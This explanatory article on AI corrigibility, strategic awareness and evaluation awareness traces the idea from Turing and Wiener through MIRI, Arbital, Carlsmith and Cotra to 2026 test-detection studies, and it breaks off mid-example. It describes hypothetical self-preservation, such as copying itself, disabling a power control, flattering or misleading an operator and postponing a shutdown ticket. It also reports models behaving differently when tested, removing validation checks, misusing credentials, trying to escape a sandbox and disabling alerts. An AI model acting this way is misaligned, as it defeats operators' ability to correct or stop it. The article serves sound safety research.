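# Corrigibility and abortability in AI systems with strategic awareness

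## Machines, off-switches and goals

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, without deceiving them or damaging their means of intervening. An operator here is the person or body with the authority to stop or change the system. A plan is abortable if an operator can call it off at any point and whatever the system has already done leaves little lasting effect. Researchers took up corrigibility and abortability because a system that chooses actions by their expected results may choose ones that keep people from stopping it, once its model of the world includes the fact that they can.

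Stopping an ordinary machine is a mechanical problem. An engineer designing the emergency stop on a lathe, a button that cuts power to the motor, has to consider whether the worker can reach it, whether the contacts might weld shut, and how long the spindle takes to run down. The engineer doesn't have to consider how the lathe will respond to the prospect of someone pressing the button, because nothing inside a lathe represents the button, the worker or the future. AI software was in much the same position in 2015, when Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues observed in *Corrigibility* that programmers who found a bug in a contemporary system could simply stop it and modify it.

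### Agents, goals and plans

The vocabulary for systems that look ahead is easiest to learn from a single task, and Nate Soares described a convenient one in a talk he gave at Google as executive director of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares asks his audience to imagine the enchantment as a computer program with two parts. One part gives a number to each possible outcome, such as 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The other part considers actions the broom could take, predicts the score each would lead to, and outputs one with a relatively high predicted score. It may not find the highest-scoring action, because a realistic list of actions is too long to check in full.

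A broom with this program is an agent, meaning that it chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. Its goal is the full cauldron. The scoring rule is its utility function, a term from economics for a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. "Prefers" here means only that an outcome has a higher number and doesn't imply feeling. Soares stresses that the broom never rebels against its code, since everything it does follows from running that code.

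Actions rarely have certain results, so the program has to compare chances. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that a cracked bucket gives the broom a 70 per cent chance of filling the cauldron and a sound bucket a 90 per cent chance. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

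where a is the action, the sum runs over every outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. For the cracked bucket this comes to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and for the sound one to 0.9. The broom takes the sound bucket.

Maximising an expected score can turn a modest goal into an open-ended one. Soares supposes that the broom is already 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare. Extra water has no value in itself under the utility function, but any action that reduces the remaining 0.1 per cent of doubt raises the expected score. So the broom keeps fetching pails, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim, and the workshop floods.

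A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead to its goal, such as picking up the bucket, walking to the well, drawing water, walking back and pouring. Holding the bucket earns no score of its own. It is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it helps achieve the final goal. Instrumental goals are hard to foresee because a search for high-scoring actions will find them without a programmer writing them into the system. Soares names acquiring resources and remaining operational as two that would serve most objectives a highly capable system could have.

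Hand-written utility functions are mainly a tool for thinking. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, and the training procedure computes a number (the reward) for how well it did, then adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early relative of this method, used in checkers programs that scored each possible move on a fixed list of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time, such a program stopped playing and used its record of past games to work out which weighting of those factors best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

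The reward shapes an AI system's behaviour during training, but nobody can tell from the reward alone what goal the finished system will pursue. Soares compares training to natural selection, which "graded" human ancestors only on reproductive success, yet produced creatures who care about good food, beauty and love, and who use birth control. A trained system might likewise pursue something that was merely correlated with high reward in training. How closely any actual trained system resembles a maximiser of expected utility is an empirical question, and the utility function is best treated as an idealisation that makes the reasoning exact. But the possible gap between reward and goal is one of the plainer reasons for operators to want a working off-switch, because they may discover only once the system is in use that they trained or specified the wrong thing.

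### Stopping, undoing and changing

Suppose Mickey comes back and finds the floor under water. He might want a shutdown, after which the broom takes no further action. If he only wants it to pause while he crosses the room and then carry on, that is an interruption. He might want the afternoon's work undone, with the furniture dry and the well no lower than before. The nearest thing an operator can ask for is an abort, which stops the plan midway in a way that leaves little lasting effect from what the system has already done. Or he might still want a full cauldron and object only to the broom's utility function. Then he wants correction, a change to the system itself, after which it may go on working for years.

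A programmer working on everyday software can stop a program, restore yesterday's files, edit the code and restart it, hardly noticing that these are separate actions. The differences matter once a system acts on the world outside its own computer. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has begun to construct a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has put up, parts of the agent have to stay active for hours or days, so the operator does not get the shutdown they asked for. An abort therefore requires further action from the system or careful preparation beforehand, while a shutdown in the strict sense forbids further action.

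Switching off an AI may not stop other machines it has built to do its task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, discusses this problem in *Abortable plans*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong. The word "stop" therefore needs a careful definition. Soares pointed out in his talk that a broom could satisfy a technical definition of suspension while a second program it had started kept filling the cauldron.

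An agent might also have grounds to resist a change of goal, even if nobody proposed to turn it off. A broom that Mickey reprograms to sweep the floor keeps running but no longer works to fill the cauldron, and by its old utility function that is about as bad as being switched off. Soares and colleagues nonetheless chose the shutdown button as their test case because shutting a system down is "a brute form of correction" and simple enough to write down in a few equations. They stressed that they did not expect anyone to attach their mathematical button to a real machine. But if researchers cannot specify an agent that leaves one button alone, they are unlikely to manage subtler kinds of correction.

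### From Turing to the wiki pages

Alan Turing raised the idea of turning off an intelligent machine in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". He supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that the human species ought to feel greatly humbled even so. He was interested in the humiliation and mentioned the power switch only as a concession, in a clause that starts "even if we could". He did not ask what might prevent its use. In another talk of the same period, he expected machines to take control at some stage, as they threaten to do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and again did not dwell on the switch.

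Nine years later Wiener did ask what might prevent its use, and his answer was speed. A machine that processes data faster than people can follow may finish the damage before anyone understands what it is doing, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He therefore rejected the assumption that people can always intervene in a machine because they made it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, a switch within reach is useless to an operator who lacks the information to decide whether to press it. Wiener also told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, decades before Soares did. He added a more mundane and perhaps more convincing example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock because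 he learns six months late that he should have halted production.

Wiener advised people to be quite sure that a machine's purpose is the one they really desire before starting it, if they cannot effectively interfere with it afterward. In all these cases, the obstacle is that humans are too slow or know too little to interfere. The bottle factory does nothing to keep its owner from the switch. Wiener came closer to the later problem in a short passage on slavery, which said that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, but he did not connect this to the off-switch.

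The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper that appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so its utility function assigns a very low value to actions that let someone switch it off. It will therefore act to prevent that, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal for the robot, just as holding the bucket is for the broom.

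In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that some listeners at his lectures had objected to the claim, saying that he was treating machines as people or that the logic held only for creatures that had evolved. He replied that it holds for anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, though he allowed exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off. Chess programs seem to raise a more pressing worry. They had existed for decades and had never defended their power supply, because a program that searches only board positions has no move that affects it. Omohundro was speaking of "sufficiently powerful" systems, meaning ones that can model the effects of their actions in the world, but he was fairly vague about how much power was sufficient.

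By the time of the 2015 paper, the question had become whether anyone could design a capable agent without the incentive Omohundro described. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement dated 18 October, presented corrigibility as a new problem area, and the paper went to a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January. Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They listed four requirements for a corrigible agent, tried several ways of writing a utility function that would meet the demands of a shutdown button, and reported that none succeeded. Nayebi (2026), a paper for a workshop on machine ethics, still starts from the 2015 account of corrigibility and describes the aim as a system that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray.

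Soares and colleagues also began to address the question Omohundro had left open. They wrote that simple agents are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button. Trouble arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. This describes the problem behaviors well but does not specify which abilities make them available to an agent.

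Yudkowsky discussed when an off-switch becomes a problem in a group of pages written between about 2015 and 2017 for Arbital, a wiki of explanatory articles. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says there is probably no need to worry about an AI that tries to keep people from its off-switch until the AI knows that it has one and that pressing it will prevent the AI from achieving its other goals. The AI must also use this knowledge to choose actions, since a reference program might store both facts and do nothing with them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* joins the two conditions and adds that the machine-learning systems of that time were nowhere near meeting them. On this account, the off-switch becomes a problem when a system combines strategic awareness with cross-domain consequentialism. Strategic awareness means having a world-model that includes the facts that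 the system is an AI on a computer and that people can switch it off. Cross-domain consequentialism is the ability to plan backwards from a goal through steps in different fields of knowledge.

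## Strategic awareness and reasoning across domains

Strategic awareness covers more than the computer and its off-switch. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines it as a world-model containing strategically important general facts about the larger world, such as the existence of an Internet that connects to more hardware. In a separate Arbital entry, *Big-picture strategic awareness*, he adds the programmers, whom the system can model as agents with their own beliefs and goals. A system is "aware" of these facts if they are part of the model it uses to predict events, much as the position of the pieces is part of a chess program's model, even if it doesn't hold them as English sentences.

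### From the hardware to the operator

Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a hospital, and its goal is to keep the shelves full. At first its world-model contains patients, suppliers and delivery vans but not the computer it runs on, so nothing that happens to the computer affects its predictions. Then it learns that it is a program on a server in the basement. It can now recognize that a flood in the basement concerns it, though it can't yet work out what a flood would do to its orders.

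Next the system learns that someone can switch off the server, which would stop the program. It can now predict that if this happens on Tuesday, it will place no more orders that week. This prediction doesn't affect its choices until it also infers that the shelves are less likely to stay full without its orders. It then has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Copying itself to a second machine or disabling the remote power control would lead to a better outcome by its own scoring rule, unless the precaution's drawbacks outweigh the benefit or the designers have found a way to cancel the advantage.

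A system that knows only this much would treat the switch like a power cut, as a hazard with some probability. If it also learns that the chief pharmacist operates the switch, and that she will use it if she comes to believe the system is ordering the wrong drugs, it can leave the switch alone and try to influence her beliefs. According to Yudkowsky, such a system might by default look for ways to make the programmers decide against a shutdown and to keep them from acquiring beliefs that would lead to one. It might send the pharmacist a flattering report, leave a bad order out of the log, or behave well only while she is watching. Engineers can protect the switch from tampering by putting it on a separate circuit, but this doesn't stop the system from manipulating the person who operates it.

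Yudkowsky distinguishes a rough grasp of the big picture from a detailed understanding of Internet security or the programmers' psychology, and thinks a system might have the first well before the second. If so, that rough grasp could give it a reason to avoid shutdown before it had the skill to do so. Operators might then see clumsy attempts fail, which would be a useful warning. But a system with even a rough model of its operators might predict that a failed attempt would get it switched off, and wait.

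### Plans that cross several fields

"Consequentialism" in this literature refers to a cognitive ability, not the ethical theory. Yudkowsky defines it in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. The agent does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. The broom that takes the undamaged bucket is a consequentialist in this sense.

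The agent models P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X, and picks an X that makes this probability high. In a chess program, X is a legal chess move, so no amount of search leads the program to guard its power supply. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that an agent of this kind can use only instrumental strategies within the range it can effectively search. Cross-domain consequentialism extends that range to actions that work through effects in many domains.

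Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal could study the other's work and come up with a dam reinforced by honeycomb, but a human could. He grouped the AI programs of the time with the bee and the beaver, including those that could learn a variety of Atari games with little preparation, because they couldn't relate one field to another.

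His example of a plan that does cross fields is making a chess move to get a carton of milk. A good move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, the money rents a car, and the player drives the car to the supermarket. An agent can find this plan by backward chaining, which means starting from the outcome and repeatedly asking what would bring it about, until it reaches something it can do now, in this case moving a piece. The agent has to know about chess, prize money, car hire and roads, and see how each connects to the next.

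An AI system that searches for plans across several domains can find a way to prevent a shutdown without having any wish to survive. Suppose its task is to finish a long simulation by Sunday, but a technician plans to power down the server running the simulation on Friday. The technician works from a list of tickets, and the ticketing software lets any account on the network postpone a ticket. The system could therefore keep the server on by postponing the technician's ticket. This plan combines facts about hardware, office routine and software permissions, and none of its steps takes much skill.

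### Each ability on its own

A program can describe its off-switch accurately without causing its operators any trouble. A text generator might correctly describe where its servers are, who can stop them and how a machine might prevent it, because such descriptions are common in the text it learned from. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses a system like GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which receives the opening words of "an excellent business plan" and writes the rest. The system produces a plan, but it is planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it writes the text to promote its own objectives. A sophisticated model of the world wouldn't change this unless the system used it to choose what to do.

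Keeping knowledge separate from planning is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that many proposals for "oracles", systems that only answer questions, involve asking the oracle for a plan and having people carry it out. He adds that an AI that imitates a person making plans must represent that planning internally. Carlsmith allows that a GPT-3-like system might do something like agentic planning as it generates text, and says that this would not necessarily be directly visible in its outputs. Developers can also connect a text generator to software that executes whatever it writes, so generating a paragraph about how to postpone a ticket may cause the software to postpone one.

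Carlsmith thinks AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, lacks strategic awareness because its models are limited to the Go board, and he thinks the same holds for self-driving cars. Knowledge of more domains would not by itself give a system strategic awareness. A shipping planner might reason about storms, strikes, fuel prices and customs law without any model of itself or the computer it runs on. Its forecast for each route would be the same whether or not someone was about to unplug it, so it would have no basis for preferring a route that kept it plugged in.

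The shipping planner might not stay ignorant for long, though. Yudkowsky lists general intelligence as an ability to watch for, partly because a system that can learn new fields could learn that it has an off-switch. If the shipping planner read company email to predict strikes, it could come across a memo about replacing it.

A system needs both strategic awareness and cross-domain reasoning to work out a reason to resist shutdown, but it might come to resist without reasoning. Yudkowsky calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they behave somewhat as if they chose actions for their results but make no explicit forecasts. A program that learned Pong by reinforcement learning may only be repeating movements that won in the past. Training could similarly reinforce a habit that happens to keep a system running. A machine's failure to stop on request is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that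 it understood what stopping meant.

### Situational awareness and other neighbouring terms

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave "situational awareness" its usual meaning in 2022, in an essay for the blog Cold Takes, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She used the term for a cluster of skills. They include making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped one, knowing one's position relative to others who may have power over one, and understanding how one's actions affect them. (Pfau and Millwood, in *Situational Awareness*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, record an unrelated use of the phrase, for how well human decision-makers understand the state of AI.)

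Cotra was mainly interested in what a system understands about its own training. She expected that by the end of training, the kind of AI system she imagined would understand its human evaluators as well as a literature student understands how a professor's politics affect grades. She described a spectrum that starts with computer-controlled characters in video games, which show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. Dogs are much further along, since they seem to understand that they are less likely to get yelled at for stealing food if nobody is looking.

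Situational awareness and strategic awareness overlap, but a system can have part of one without the other. A language model may recognise that a conversation is a test without considering its servers or off switch, and a system whose programmers have told it about its off switch may know nothing about how they trained it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising oneself as an AI, telling one context from another, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future existence or modification (labelled "strategic awareness"), and predicting one's own behaviour. These levels are useful for sorting experiments, but a system won't necessarily acquire them in order.

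Carlsmith also uses the term "strategic awareness", but he asks for more than Yudkowsky does because he was writing about whether AI systems might disempower humanity. On his definition, a planning system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. As a loose test, he suggests that the system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as humans can. The hospital's ordering system could fail this test and still have a reason to protect its switch, because it only needs to know that it can't order medicines while it is off.

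None of these definitions refers to consciousness. Cotra thinks that laboratory mice plausibly have a somewhat stable sense of self and may understand that humans control their surroundings, but they have no notion of science or of why they are in an experiment. A program might have all the facts about the laboratory but no experiences. Yudkowsky similarly argues on Arbital that what a program does matters, regardless of whether we call it "intelligent".

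General intelligence is a capacity to learn. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes it as the much more widely applicable intelligence that sets humans apart from chimpanzees. A system might use that capacity to become strategically aware, but it could also remain ignorant of its own situation for a time. Programmers could also give a narrower system the facts about its situation directly.

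### The expected routes

Yudkowsky listed three ways a system could acquire strategic awareness. Its programmers might teach it the relevant facts. It might be general enough to learn them on its own. Or it might begin as a specialist in improving itself, become more general by doing so, and then learn the facts.

He wanted developers to have workable solutions ready before AI systems gained these abilities. They should finish a design that removes a system's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button before the system can work out that it will take no further actions once its computer is off. They should also deal with its incentive to deceive its programmers, and have a detector in place for the first signs of concealment, before it can model their beliefs. He reasoned that the best defence is an AI that isn't looking for ways past the defences, and that developers can't count on making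 a system like this once it has started looking. For the same reason, he warned against waiting for these abilities to appear before thinking about the problem.

Researchers who wanted to follow this advice had very little to experiment on. The algorithms of the time were "nowhere near" the threshold, and Yudkowsky thought they would not have reached it even if someone had deliberately tried to explain the big picture to them. Most corrigibility problems were therefore hard to produce in a real program without rigging the demonstration, so most of the research dealt with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power.

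### Language models learn the facts

The most capable AI systems are no longer "nowhere near" strategic awareness. Language models first learned the relevant facts, and only later became able to act on them over a long task. They learned these facts mostly through general learning, the second of Yudkowsky's routes, though developers also tell models directly what they are. In the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) explained why training would reward such knowledge. A model that understands how its developers train it can make better predictions, and people find it more useful if it knows, for instance, that it can't have heard of events after its training ended.

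Early language models had patchy knowledge of themselves. In her Cold Takes essay, Cotra observed that GPT-3 could identify itself as a language model trained by OpenAI with the right prompt, but couldn't consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. By early 2023 she saw the "first inklings" of improvement. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, could search the web for mentions of itself and connect a user with what he had tweeted about it. But models of that period often failed when asked to write code that called them through OpenAI's programming interface. Cotra expected more skills of this sort to appear without a sharp line between unaware and aware systems.

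In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests for such skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which the model must reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Some models correctly replied in German. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus inferred that it was taking part in a study of AI self-awareness, although the prompt had not mentioned one. In both cases the model applied a fact about itself in a single reply, which takes more than reciting the fact but much less than planning with it.

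### Telling a test from real use

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested, more than any other part of situational awareness. Developers worry that a model with this ability may behave differently in tests, which would make the results a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of how well models distinguish tests from real use, summarised in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Needham's group collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were tests. They reported an AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives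 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agentic tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, 413 newer test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families outscored the older ones. Both the transcripts and the questions had changed, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 should not be read as a year's progress. Li and colleagues found that the choice of transcripts affects scores, with the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounting for 11.25 per cent of the variation.

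Both groups asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. The bound also depends on whether the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated a direction from the average difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of prompt, then tested whether that direction also separated ordinary benchmark questions from real chats. It did in every model,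 with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

A second AI system, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would contain one. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side, it became more likely to say that it was being tested, so the direction has at least some influence on behaviour. They also found the distinction in early versions of two models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Researchers who count only what models say about being tested may therefore miss much of what the models represent.

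*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as well, so it is not limited to American models.

### From recognising a test to acting on it

Some measurements from late 2026 come close to testing whether models use what they know about their situation to choose actions. Anthropic's investigators applied interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge model then scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the audited model's actions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the scores indicated an effect on some concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per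 cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task and calls it "very tentative".

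Researchers at OpenAI found the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models on a test called "Respect warnings" with the same models in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. They wrongly wrote the same in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases.

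The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. Some thought they were meant to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, which gave them reason to distrust the warnings, and they succeeded in only 22.8 per cent. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, these models formed a view of what the testers wanted and acted on it, which is at least a rudimentary version of the hospital system's interest in what the pharmacist believes.

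Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may understand how people test and monitor them better than its researchers believe. If so, Anthropic has less reason to be confident that the models can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

The evidence that AI systems can plan across fields comes from longer tasks, where they run into obstacles and look for ways round them. OpenAI has given auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. According to Infobae, the agents caught models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and trying to get out of an isolated environment to recover lost data. A model that does this has connected its task to facts about accounts, permissions and networks.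 Because the agents were searching intensively for failures, their findings show that such behaviour occurs but are weak evidence of how often.

Such cases also do not show that a model was trying to avoid being stopped. One OpenAI agent turned off security alerts, which help people monitor a system, after a user told it not to send messages on Slack. It had interpreted the instruction as covering the alerts too.

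## Earlier systems that were not expected to resist interruption

The best-known AI systems up to GPT-3 in 2020 could not have disabled an alert to finish a task, because none combined strategic awareness with planning across domains. They fell short in different ways, and some had more of the necessary capabilities than one might expect.

### What each system lacked

An industrial controller is a small computer that reads sensors and sets motors and valves, running the same program many times a second. It often represents its off-switch, because engineers commonly connect the emergency stop to one of its inputs to keep the program from restarting the line by itself. But the controller makes no forecasts. Its program gives a fixed response to each combination of inputs, without comparing possible futures.

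Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, compared possible futures by searching roughly 200 million positions a second. But like any chess program, it searched only board positions, so its search could not include a power cut.

DeepMind's Atari-playing systems, which date from 2013, learned from the pixels on the screen and the score. The same method worked on dozens of games, but each trained network normally played only one. The best-known system, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimated how much future score each joystick movement would lead to and chose the highest, without simulating later moves. Nothing on the screen showed the computer that ran the network.

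AlphaGo combined search with learned judgement and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. Its programmers had it resign when its estimated chance of winning fell too low, and it resigned the one game it lost to Lee. A loss in Go counts the same whether the player resigns or plays to the end, so AlphaGo's goal gave it no reason to play on.

Driver-assistance software is the closest to a counterexample, because a person may take over from it many times in one journey. It registers the driver's foot on the brake and hands back control. Its steering also affects how often this happens, since the driver will soon grab the wheel if the car drifts towards the kerb. But the software plans only a few seconds ahead, and nothing in that plan makes a handover worse than carrying on. Yudkowsky described a sufficiently advanced AI as one that people have to think about in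 a qualitatively different way from robotic cars, which puts his threshold somewhere above this software.

Text predictors of the GPT-3 period had the broad knowledge that the game-playing systems lacked. They could write about off-switches, but they normally did not use what they wrote to choose actions. Their task also gave them little reason to stay on, because developers had trained them to predict the next piece of a text, and running for longer would not make a prediction more accurate.

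| System | Does it represent its off-switch? | Does it represent what pressing it would do to its goal? | Can its actions affect the switch? | Does it plan outside one domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial controller | Often, as one input signal | No | Normally not, as the stop circuit bypasses the program | No, it doesn't plan |
| Deep Blue | No | No | No | No |
| Atari learners | No | No | No | No |
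| AlphaGo | No | No | No | No |
| Driver-assistance software | Yes, as the driver's override | No | Indirectly, through how it drives | No |
| GPT-3-era text predictors | In text, if the prompt raises it | In text, without using it to choose | Only if a person or other software acts on the text | It can write such plans but doesn't normally act on them |

These answers are based on how engineers built the systems, not on experiments. Those for text predictors are the least certain, because they depend on what people connected the model to.

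### The program that paused Tetris

One game-playing program seems to be an exception. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) was written for a joke conference, but it describes a working program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System. When the program was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused.

The program reads the 2,048 bytes of the console's working memory. It uses a short recording of Murphy playing to find memory locations whose values tend to rise, on the assumption that winning means some number going up. It then chooses button presses by search, using an emulator (a software copy of the console) to try a sequence, inspect the resulting memory and rewind. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds, commits to the ten frames with the best prospects, and searches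 again.

Murphy's program played Tetris very badly. Each piece it placed earned a few points, so it stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. As the screen filled up, the futures it emulated began to include the end of the game. The button that pauses the game was among its moves because Murphy had pressed it in his recording to get through the menus. Murphy suspects that the program scored a paused game as modest progress, since some bytes, such as the one that tracks the music, probably kept advancing.

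This resembles the shutdown problem in that a search predicted an ending with a poor score and chose an action that prevented it. But the ending was a state of the game. The 2,048 bytes held no information about the emulator, Murphy's computer or Murphy, and pausing Tetris did nothing to keep the program itself running. If anything, pausing made Murphy more likely to stop it. In another game, Bubble Bobble, the program once paused for about a thousand frames until a good future turned up. Murphy eventually stopped that run, partly because it "was getting pretty pausey" and he wanted to try other games before his deadline. A system that understood its situation would have had a reason to keep Murphy interested so that he would let it run.

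The program avoided drops in certain numbers, and the end of a Tetris game happened to cause one. It did not avoid endings in general. Early in Bubble Bobble, it gave up lives because dying put the character back in the corner and so looked like a fast way to get there.

The case fits the account on Arbital and makes it more specific. Searching for good outcomes was enough to make a program avoid an ending once it could predict and affect that ending. The program could not interfere with the real off-switch only because the switch was outside the console's memory.

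### Interruption as a lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions Murphy's program as an agent that learned to pause Tetris, but the program found the pause by searching ahead, not by learning from earlier defeats. The paper's own subject is learning agents, and they are the main reason to qualify the claim that simple systems leave their off-switches alone. A learner that has no idea what an interruption is can still come to avoid interruptions by trial and error, if they reduce its reward and its actions affect how often they happen.

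Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Corrigibility* the year before, give the example of a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work then averages 0.5 at best, and the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions bias it against the more important job even though its designers chose the right rewards. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

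Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts with a change in where the interruption happens. They treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, where the warehouse story has it as an event in the robot's surroundings. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action a after a history h of actions and observations. The interruption scheme adds three things: a function I(h) between 0 and 1 that determines when to interrupt, such as when an operator sends a signal or the robot nears a cliff; an interruption policy, π_INT, such as "stop moving"; and a cap, θ, on the probability that an interruption takes effect. The agent then acts on a mixture:

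π_θ(a | h) = θ I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) × π(a | h)

The cap must start below 1 and rise towards it during training, because a robot that someone always stops at the door never learns what the outdoor job is worth. One proposed schedule sets θ at 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a state. With c at 0.1, the operator's signal would work at most 90 per cent of the time on the first visit and 99 per cent on the hundredth. This unreliability is a drawback in an emergency stop, though it diminishes with training.

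A policy is safely interruptible, on their definition, if for every choice of I and π_INT there is a schedule with θ rising to 1 under which

V(best policy) − V(learned policy) → 0

Both values V are calculated from the situations the interrupted agent actually reaches, but on the assumption of no further interruptions. The agent should end up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again. It will then neither avoid nor seek interruptions.

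An example from their proofs is small enough to work by hand. In state 1, an agent can do a steady job, which gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in state 1, or a better job, which gives a reward of 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, the next job also gives a reward of 1, but the operator may step in and force an action that gives 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

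- Better jobs for ever, without interruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2
- The steady job for ever: 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8
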